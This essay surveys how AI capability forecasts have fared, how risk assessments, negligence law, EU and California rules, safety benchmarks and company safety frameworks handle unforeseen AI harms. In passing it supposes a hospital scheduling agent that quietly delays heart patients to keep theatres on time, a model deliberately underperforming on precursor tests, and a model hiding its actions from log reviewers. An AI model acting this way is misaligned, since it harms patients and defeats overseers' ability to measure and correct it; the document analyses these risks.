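The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts, mostly on particular threats such as AI, pandemics or nuclear war, went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Participants had incentives both to be accurate and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

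By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four questions about AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
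| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress. The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500.

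The forecasters expected far too much of green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The tournament therefore gives no general reason to trust whichever group is more optimistic about a technology.

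Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters clearly beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Institute explains that these rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

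Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw, whether from AI or anything else. The data therefore don't show that people who worry about AI are better forecasters.

The superforecasters also gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, so they did not assume that AI couldn't achieve it. But most companies would struggle to justify paying for a safeguard against something with a 1 in 43 chance of happening within three years, unless the harm would be very large.

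### Thirteen months of the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on work that people had been paid to do. Its 240 projects, mostly bought from freelancers, included product designs, architectural plans, animations and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, and the whole set had cost over $140,000. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files. Human judges then compared its work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

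Mazeika and colleagues called AI systems "far from capable" of doing the range of remote work on their own, though they also noted that models were steadily improving. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* presented the result, a failure rate of more than 97%, as a reality check. Both descriptions were accurate at the time.

By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Digital Matters' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) lists the figures Anthropic published in November: 17.9% for Fable 5.1, 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 41.3% for Fable 5.2. On 240 projects, that is a rise from 6 successes to 99 in thirteen months. The score doubled about every three months. That pace can't last long, since two more doublings would take the score past 100%.

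Some of the increase came from better working conditions. For its July results, the Center gave each model more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second AI agent to act as a demanding client and return poor work. Because the test conditions changed, nobody can say exactly how much of the gain came from the models themselves. This offers little reassurance to a developer who relies on a limit to what AI can do, because users can also buy software and add a critic.

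Fable 5.2 still fails most of the projects, and they leave out much of what makes jobs difficult. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could take over whole professions. Brand and Burnham's employer, the research organisation Epoch AI, has tried AI on its own staff's work. In an early attempt the AI failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the leading models were scoring 65% on a larger set. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

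The Center also found that a model's success rate does not fall on projects that take a professional longer. A skilled person can transcribe music quickly, but AI still could not do it in July, while models finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. The makers of the programming assistant felt safe because it could not finish a day's work. That time limit may be informative about software, but it would be a poor guide to what the same model could do in other fields.

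### Forecasts that came too early

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Anyone who assumed in 1965 that machines would still be unable to do this in 1985 was right, and could have built a safe system on that assumption.

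Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a Toronto audience in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The ten years ended in autumn 2026, and hospitals are still training radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, that he had been talking about reading scans, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software that reads scans well does not replace radiologists, because they also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for the result.

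Driverless cars came later than some companies predicted. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla's robotaxis started carrying paying passengers in June 2025, with a small fleet in Austin and an employee in each car. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

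Levy and Murnane thought a computer would struggle to make a left turn, while Musk thought computers would be driving a million cars by 2020. Much of the gap between these predictions comes from the difference between being able to make the turn and making it every day without killing anyone. American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for each death on the road, so a thousand trouble-free miles in a test car are very weak evidence that it is safe.

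### Models that prove theorems and miscount mugs

AI is still unreliable on some very easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. For example, a model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so that researchers can see whether a model has the skill or just got lucky once.

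The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and given several tries, they could solve at least one problem in every family. Their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required correct answers on repeated tries and across the variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Weaker models did far worse, with a gap of up to 80 percentage points between what they could do at least once and what they could do every time.

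A small error rate can produce much of this drop. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. A hospital that wants to automate a routine task has to consider the lower figure.

A model's failure at a task does not show that it is harmless, since attackers can usually try again. Nor does failure at an easy task, such as counting mugs, show that a model can't do anything difficult. Kelly and colleagues note that frontier models have contributed to computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem and the generalised Riemann hypothesis, two of the hardest subjects in mathematics.

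### What people remember

A claim that AI will never do something can be refuted at any time but never confirmed. In any given year, some of these claims have failed and others are still unresolved, and articles tend to cover only the failures. The four claims at the start of this section therefore show that clever people can be wrong about limits, but not how often they are. Predictions with a date can be checked once the date passes, which is why the failures of Simon and Musk are so easy to count.

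Benchmark scores can mislead when questions are selected because models get them wrong. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) describes how nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions for an extremely hard academic test, and the organisers rejected any that leading models could already answer. GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the test came out in early 2025. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives 48.4% for Google's Gemini 3, and Anthropic reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools. The progress is real, but the selection process guaranteed a low starting point. Kelly and colleagues similarly kept only easy questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so their test will make AI look less reliable than it is on easy questions in general.

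The tournament is better evidence than either, because its organisers chose the questions in advance and could not select the ones people would get wrong. But it covers only four AI results over about three years of unusually fast progress. Experts in a 1965 tournament might well have overestimated progress instead.

This evidence supports giving much wider ranges than people usually give, but not assuming that AI can do anything. Theorems about limits have held up, and many achievements came decades later than predicted. When someone gives a reason why AI cannot do a task, it helps to check whether the reason rules out the task itself or only the methods in use at the time. If forecasters in 2022 had given an Olympiad gold by 2025 a 15% chance instead of 2%, they would still have considered it unlikely, but a developer reading the forecast would have had a reason to prepare.

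## What an assessment of foreseeable risks covers and misses

The forecasters of 2022 gave an Olympiad gold medal too low a probability, but they did consider it, because the tournament's organisers asked them about it. A company that assesses its own product has to write the questions itself, and it may leave some out.

### A standard assessment, step by step

International standards set out much the same risk management process for most industries, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) examines it stage by stage. Assessors decide what the system is for and how much risk is acceptable. They then list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is, compare each risk with the acceptable level, and reduce those that exceed it.

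Suppose a hospital wants to schedule surgery with an AI agent, a system that acts on its own instead of just answering questions. The assessors talk to the surgeons and list four hazards. The agent might book two patients into one theatre, confuse two people with the same name, stop working for a day, or leak medical records.

Next they estimate each hazard's likelihood and severity. If hazard *i* happens *pᵢ* times a year and kills *sᵢ* people on average each time, the expected number of deaths per year is the sum of *pᵢ* × *sᵢ* over the list. Say this comes to 0.02, or an average of one death every fifty years.

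The hospital has decided to accept no more than 0.01. Older industries have official limits on acceptable risk. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British regulators treat a nuclear plant's yearly risk of killing someone as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Companies that build the most advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which they must add safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues point out that such thresholds often leave out the circumstances that turn an ability into a harm, such as who wants to attack which target.

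The engineers then test the agent on patients who share a name and on busy days. As safeguards, staff will enter a date of birth with every name and keep a paper copy of the schedule. The estimate falls to 0.01, and the hospital approves the agent.

But the developer had trained the agent to keep the operating theatres running on time. Complicated heart operations often overrun, so the agent has learned to move heart patients down the list, and eventually one of them dies waiting. Nobody listed this hazard, so nobody estimated it or compared it with the limit. The tests included no such patient, checking dates of birth doesn't prevent the delay, and anyone monitoring the agent would have seen punctuality improve. If the unlisted hazard causes an average of 0.1 deaths a year, the safeguards cut the true total from 0.12 to 0.11, while the hospital's records show the risk halving from 0.02 to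 0.01.

AI developers have more trouble with the first list than hospitals do. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, so there is no obvious place to stop listing. Databases of past AI incidents rely mostly on voluntary reports, which over-represent incidents that got public attention, and they can't contain anything that hasn't happened. Published catalogues of AI risks help, but Ziosi and colleagues cite a warning that these catalogues can look more complete than they are.

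The later steps can go wrong too, for instance when testers give a model worse tools than its users will have. More testing can correct a bad estimate, but it will only correct an incomplete list of risks if the testers are free to notice things they weren't looking for.

### Why negligence law stops at the foreseeable

The hospital and the developer might say that no one could have expected them to think of the heart patients. American courts take this defence seriously in negligence cases. Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that foreseeability can decide whether a defendant owed a duty of care, whether they breached it, and whether the injury was too remote from the breach to count.

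Early English law mostly made wrongdoers pay for the direct results of their actions, whether or not those results were foreseeable. Foreseeability became central in the nineteenth century, as industry created new kinds of accident and courts looked for a way to limit liability. There are still good reasons for limiting liability to foreseeable harm. It seems unfair to blame people for freak accidents, and people cannot guard against a danger they have no notice of. The threat of damages also does little to make anyone more careful about something that hasn't occurred to them.

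The best-known case on duty is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, from 1928. A railway guard accidentally knocked loose a passenger's package of fireworks, which exploded and injured Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some way off. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to a person in her position. Judge Andrews disagreed, arguing that everyone owes a general duty of care and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, when it decides how far liability extends. Most American states still consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, but Arizona and Wisconsin have stopped doing so.

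At the breach stage, jurors weigh the chance of injury, its severity and the precautions available. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant who omits a precaution is careless if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. If a $500 precaution would prevent a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss, the expected loss is $1,000 and the defendant should have paid for the precaution. *P* is the probability a reasonable person would have estimated at the time. If no reasonable person would have thought of the harm, *P* is effectively zero and so is the amount worth spending to prevent it, as in the hospital's calculation.

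Courts can find an injury foreseeable even if no one could have predicted exactly how it would happen. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. The court held that the death was foreseeable.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable therefore depends a lot on how broadly someone describes it. Almost anyone could have predicted that a scheduling agent would make some mistake and a patient would die, but hardly anyone would have predicted that it would postpone heart operations because they overrun. Defendants prefer the specific description, and plaintiffs prefer the general one.

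Abungu wants courts to use the broad description when they decide whether a developer owed a duty, so that any personal injury resulting from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of an autonomous agent would count as foreseeable (misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The developer could still persuade a jury that it took reasonable care or that the injury was too remote. At present, in states such as New York that look closely at the facts of each case, a judge might dismiss the claim before a jury hears it.

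Abungu's main argument is that developers chose the unpredictability when they used deep learning for its better performance instead of simpler models that people can inspect, such as decision trees. This is convincing for a hospital scheduler, which could run on explicit rules, but less so for a general-purpose agent, since no decision tree can do the same job. Still, the developer chose to release an agent it could not predict, and that is probably enough to support Abungu's argument.

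A broad category of harm helps an injured patient get to trial, but it is of little use to an engineer. Every agent might malfunction and hurt someone, and that risk is too general to test for. Courts could come to call nearly all injuries foreseeable while most of the ways they happen are still missing from every developer's list of risks.

### What the rules tell developers to look for

Legislators have adopted the courts' language of foreseeability. The European Commission's *Article 9*, a July 2026 consolidated text of that article of the EU's AI Act, requires providers of high-risk systems to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. Providers must also estimate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and evaluate any other risks that appear in data they collect after the system goes on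 the market.

The Act therefore does allow for unforeseen risks, but mostly after they have appeared. Its clause on safeguards is narrower. It requires providers to adopt measures against the risks they identified as known or reasonably foreseeable, and doesn't mention risks that emerge from later data. This gap is probably small, because providers have to repeat the whole process throughout the system's life, and a risk that has turned up in the data is known the next time. But someone may be affected before then. The Act also requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance, which is a sensible check for expected failures but unlikely to find others.

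Nobody has to comply with Article 9 yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, an amending law postponed it until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The law postponed it partly because the European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards. By October they had published one, on quality management.

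General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code or by other means. Unlike following an official standard, following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, according to the Parliament's briefing.

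The code goes further than Article 9 by asking companies to search for risks. Those that sign its safety chapter must always assess four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes how they compile a list from broad types of risk, including threats to public health, public security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they then analyse each identified risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and repeat the process until every risk is acceptable.

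The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires the tests to include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour. Companies will often have to use methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk, which is roughly one with large effects across the EU. This puts the burden of proof on a company that wants to assume its model is harmless, much as capability caution would. It would not help the hospital's patient, because a single death is not a systemic risk.

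California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI legislation. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, to publish a safety framework and assess catastrophic risks. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the law's definition of a catastrophic risk, which begins "a foreseeable and material risk". A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. It must also involve a frontier model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

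The definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable risks, so the duty to assess such risks would not cover a disaster that nobody could have foreseen, however many people it killed. It also would not cover many small harms that are not part of a single incident. The same definition applies to what companies report about models that only their own staff use. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, says that companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

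The law defines an incident more broadly. According to National Law Review, a "critical safety incident" includes loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, with no requirement that anyone foresaw it. California can therefore learn about some unforeseen problems after they occur, as the EU can under Article 9. Of the three texts, only the voluntary code clearly instructs companies to look for them.

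### What safety benchmarks test

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and sorts them by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it. These categories are known as the Rumsfeld matrix, after the American defence secretary who made "unknown unknowns" famous in 2002.

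| Category | Kind of risk | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Testers expect it and understand it | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Testers expect it but do not fully understand it | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Researchers have documented it, but safety testers overlook it | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Nobody has foreseen it | 2 |

In the largest group of benchmarks, 81% of the total, testers typically give a model a fixed set of prompts, such as tricks that have got past safeguards before or requests for insults. With the 33 benchmarks on known unknowns, testers look for new versions of a familiar problem, often by using software to rewrite a prompt repeatedly until a version gets past the safeguards.

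The figure of two for unknown unknowns is less bad than it looks, because anyone who writes a fixed test for a harm has almost always thought of that harm already. In the exceptions, researchers generate many situations and watch what happens. In one, language models wrote the test questions, which let researchers discover failures they had not planned to look for. In another, several models interacted in games, so that problems could appear that no model has on its own.

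The five benchmarks on unknown knowns are more troubling. An example of an unknown known is distribution shift, in which a model performs worse on data unlike its training data. A scheduling agent trained on data from quiet summers might perform badly during a winter flu epidemic. Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem for years, so a court could easily call the resulting harm foreseeable. As with the drowned ants, an expert in a neighboring field knew about the risk, but nobody asked. Companies could find many missing risks just by reading more widely.

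Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) come with a statement of the risks they leave out. Adding one would take an afternoon and would stop readers from taking a high score as proof of general safety.

Scores can mislead even about risks that are on the list. For 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of tests the model passed or failed. Just 36 distinguish harms by severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled reason for the distinction in 14 of those. They suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations.

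In the paper's data, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real conversations, and sexual requests made up 5.93%. The paper's formula multiplies these shares by the rates of failed refusal, so the model would fail to refuse a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a sexual one about once in 110. (The paper's table gives about one in 830 for sexual content, which does not follow from its formula.) By refusal rates alone, sexual content looks like a problem about seven times as large as self-harm, but by this measure it is about 800 times as large. This correction is possible only for kinds of request that someone has thought to count.

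### What companies promise to look for

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

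Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on the search for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%, the mark for barely mentioning a subject. Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, indicate that red teams may come across new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve describes a process for finding new categories of risk. Only Meta commits to watching for new risks after release or to feeding them back into its analysis.

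Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. But it would score only 10% on unknown risks, because no company scores higher on that criterion.

Most of the frameworks cover two to four kinds of risk, and few explain why they leave out the rest. OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, one of which is that it must be measurable. A harm that nobody has thought of can't meet that condition, and a newly discovered one usually won't either. Cohere excludes several risks, including AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, because it considers studies of their likelihood immature. Capability caution warns against treating this kind of uncertainty as a reason to leave risks out.

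In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" to identify new categories of risk as they emerged, and admitted that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. The later version that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored no more than 10% for identifying new risks. The early promise shows that a large company once thought such work feasible, but not how much of it the company did.

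These scores are for documents, taken at face value. A company could search hard for unknown risks without saying so, or promise a lot and do little. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper but got no credit for it because its framework didn't promise to continue it. The scorers also used Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which was replaced in February 2026. They work for SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, although G42 scored no better than 10% on this point either. Still, outsiders can only hold companies to their promises, and companies have made almost none about unknown risks.

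### Warnings from early signs

Companies hope to anticipate a dangerous capability by testing for a precursor, an easier ability that should appear first. For example, a model that can't find a single weakness in a program is unlikely to break into a bank's computers, so its developers might test whether it can find one.

In two 2024 papers, *Declare and Justify* and *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do*, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart examined the assumptions behind testing for precursors of dangerous abilities. For such tests to give useful warning, someone must already have identified the future danger, the precursor must appear before it, testers must be able to bring out the model's full ability at the precursor, and there must be enough time between the two to act. Barnett and Thiergart thought that developers could not yet justify many of the assumptions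 behind these tests. They wanted regulators to make companies state those assumptions openly, and to halt development if the justification was inadequate.

The history of chess shows how the second assumption can fail. Someone who agreed with Hofstadter that winning at chess required general intelligence might have treated the ability to hold an ordinary conversation as the precursor, but Deep Blue won before computers had that ability.

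Developers now have much better data on trends than they had in 2024. METR's time horizons, for example, put models from several years on one scale. But the horizons are now doubling faster, which leaves less time to respond. Suppose a danger begins when models can do software tasks that take a person 40 hours, and a company sets its alarm at 5 hours, three doublings earlier. When horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, the alarm gave more than eighteen months' warning. At the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it gives less than eleven. A company that needs a year to secure its computers would have to set the alarm below 5 hours.

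Ziosi and colleagues report progress in predicting capabilities, but say that reliable forecasts remain difficult. They also warn that more capable models may make the tests less accurate. A model that deliberately did badly on a test for a precursor capability would delay the warning, leaving less time to respond before the dangerous capability appeared.

The first assumption is that somebody has identified the danger, and better trend data don't make that more likely. Developers can track their agent's hacking skill for years without learning anything about how it treats heart patients.

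### A duty to search

A natural defence of the present rules is that the law should not oblige anyone to prevent what no one could foresee. Abungu discusses a version of this defence by the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating. They argue that such an obligation violates basic principles of legality and responsibility, because it demands far more than reasonable regard for other people. They add that it would not lead to extra precautions, since by definition nobody foresees these harms.

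Abungu replies that courts that leave foreseeability out when deciding duty still consider it later in the case, so defendants keep its protection. This seems right. On the second point, Abungu largely concedes that people can't avoid what they can't anticipate, but says that courts also exist to compensate victims and that wider liability might encourage general precautions, such as more transparent models. But compensation alone is a weak reason to find a developer negligent, because an insurance fund could pay victims without a finding of fault.

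A better reply is that being liable for a harm is different from having a duty to search for it. Auditors don't guarantee that a company's accounts are free of fraud, and they aren't liable for every fraud that a competent audit would miss. But an auditor who never opened the books can't plead that the fraud was unforeseeable. An AI developer could have a similar duty to spend a certain amount of effort looking for new kinds of harm, let outsiders take part, and record the findings.

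Esper and Keating's objections have little force against a duty like this, because the developer knows in advance what it has to do and can comply fully even if it finds nothing. The duty also leads to extra precautions, since each harm the search uncovers goes on the list and can be addressed in the rest of the assessment.

Courts cannot easily impose such a duty, because they only get involved once someone has been hurt. But they already judge negligence separately from the harm it causes. Abungu repeats an example of two friends who get equally drunk and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. The damages are very different, but both drivers were equally negligent. A developer that never looks for new harms is similarly careless even if little or no harm results, and a regulator can object before anyone is hurt.

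Without a duty to look for risks, companies have a reason not to, because a company that has found a risk can no longer say that it had no notice of it. Courts try to correct for this by considering what a defendant should have known as well as what it did know, but jurors may find it hard to say that a company should have searched when none of its competitors had promised to. Industry custom is not a complete defence, as Abungu points out, and courts have sometimes decided that a whole industry was careless. Regulators could also encourage companies to search by limiting the penalties for problems they find and promptly report. For example, American pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty.

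It is harder to decide how much searching is enough. No search can prove that a list is complete, so regulators would have to specify effort, not results, and companies might then do the minimum. But two teams could roughly estimate how many hazards they have missed by listing hazards separately and comparing their lists. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Between them the teams have found 25, so about five are missing.

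The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If both teams are engineers with the same training, they will overlook the same things, their lists will overlap too much, and the estimate will be too low. It would be better to recruit one team from outside engineering. In the hospital's case, the clerk who used to schedule operations would probably have mentioned the heart patients.

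## The argument from unequal costs of error

A developer will miss some harms however carefully it searches, and some of those it finds will look unlikely. The main argument for preparing for these harms anyway is that one of the two mistakes people can make about AI's limits does more damage than the other.

Roman Yampolskiy put the argument briefly when Conn asked about capability caution. In cryptography and complexity theory (the study of how much work a computer needs to solve a problem), researchers plan for the worst case by default. Yampolskiy thought that people working on AI safety should likewise assume that AI will become maximally capable, and added, "If we are wrong we will still be in great shape." Written out in steps, the argument is:

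1. Nobody knows how capable AI will become.
2. If developers assume a low ceiling and are wrong, they may cause severe harm that nobody can reverse.
3. If developers assume a high ceiling and are wrong, they waste some effort.
4. Therefore, developers should design for the high ceiling.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises leave out how likely the harm is and how much effort it would take to prevent. Homeowners insure against fire for reasons like these. A meteorite could also wreck a house, and nobody knows where the next one will land, but hardly anyone armours the roof against meteorites.

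### What a precaution has to achieve

Suppose a company can spend $2 million on a precaution that halves the chance of a disaster that would cost it $500 million. If the chance of the disaster is *p* without the precaution, the precaution reduces the expected loss from $500*p* million to $250*p* million. The saving is more than the $2 million cost if *p* is above 0.8%. If *p* is 2%, the precaution saves $5 million on average. If *p* is 0.5%, it saves only $1.25 million, so the company would do better not to buy it.

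More generally, a precaution that costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the chance of a loss *L* is worth taking when *p* > *C* ÷ (*r* × *L*). This is Learned Hand's test for negligence, except that it counts only the part of the loss that the precaution would prevent. The threshold moves a long way as the figures change:

| Cost of precaution | Share of the chance it removes | Loss | Pays if the chance is above |
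|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 500 | 0.8% |
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 500 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 50% | 500 | 8% |
| 200 | 50% | 500 | 80% |
| 2 | 5% | 500 | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 50,000 | 0.008% |

Yampolskiy's version of the argument is the second row. If being wrong leaves everyone "in great shape", the precaution has no downside, and any chance of disaster above zero justifies it. But if the precaution has a downside, someone has to estimate that chance, at least roughly.

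Cryptographers can often ignore the burden of extra caution because it is so small. AES, the cipher that protects most web traffic, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key takes about 40% more computing but multiplies the work of an attacker who tries every key by about 340 trillion trillion trillion, so it is hardly worth arguing about how fast the attacker's computers are. AI developers have no safeguard that adds anywhere near as much protection for so little extra effort. Doubling the number of people who read a model's logs doubles the salary bill, and a model that has learned to hide its actions may still get past all of them.

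Complexity theory, Yampolskiy's other example, shows that planning for the worst case can rule out methods that work well in practice. In 1947 George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which finds the best way to allocate limited resources and is very fast on most problems that businesses have. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems on which the number of steps doubles with every added variable, so that 50 variables take more than a quadrillion steps. A planner who accepted only methods with a good worst case would have had to reject the simplex method, one of the most useful algorithms of the century.

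A precaution also has to work. For *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Conn (2017) asked six researchers and philosophers about Principle 21, which calls for planning in proportion to expected impact. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that people should devote attention to risks in proportion to how much good the attention does. A smaller risk may deserve more effort than a larger one that nobody can do much about. The fraction *r* in the formula represents how effective a precaution is, so if no safeguard can stop an AI, *r* is zero and no precaution against it is worth taking.

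Even with moderate figures, the argument justifies quite a lot of precaution. The superforecasters of 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025. If they had given the same chance to a dangerous ability, and that ability had an even chance of causing the loss of 500 once it arrived, the chance of disaster would have been 1.15%. That is above the threshold of 0.8%, so the precaution would have been worth taking even though the forecasters were almost sure it wouldn't be needed.

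The two mistakes also differ in how long they last. A company that finds a precaution pointless can drop it, which limits the waste, but a company that has published a dangerous model's weights cannot get them back.

### When the precaution is itself a danger

The third premise depends on the assumption that too much caution only wastes effort. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has disputed this assumption in the wider debate over the precautionary principle. The principle is a family of rules under which uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay preventing it.

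The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Sunstein's main target, a strong version of the precautionary principle that requires regulators to act against anything that might harm people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Sunstein objects that regulation creates risks too. Banning a new drug protects some patients from side effects but leaves others untreated. The strong version therefore forbids both regulating and not regulating, so anyone who tried to follow it would be paralysed.

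Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, applies the criticism to AI. Rules that slowed AI down would also delay its benefits, such as faster vaccine development and better models of how proteins fold. The project argues that nobody can yet judge whether this delay would be worse than the harms the rules are meant to prevent. Sunstein suspects that people overlook such delayed benefits because of loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one would enjoy an equal gain. In his view, people notice what a new technology might take away from them more than what a ban would stop them from getting.

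This is a good objection to any rule that considers only one side, but the calculation can easily include both. Suppose the makers of the programming assistant try to catch break-ins by recording everything it does on customers' servers. The records contain passwords that thieves might steal. If there is a 1% chance that the records lead to a loss of 500, the average cost of the precaution rises from 2 to 7, and the threshold rises from 0.8% to 2.8%. The company may still want the records, but it should probably remove the passwords first.

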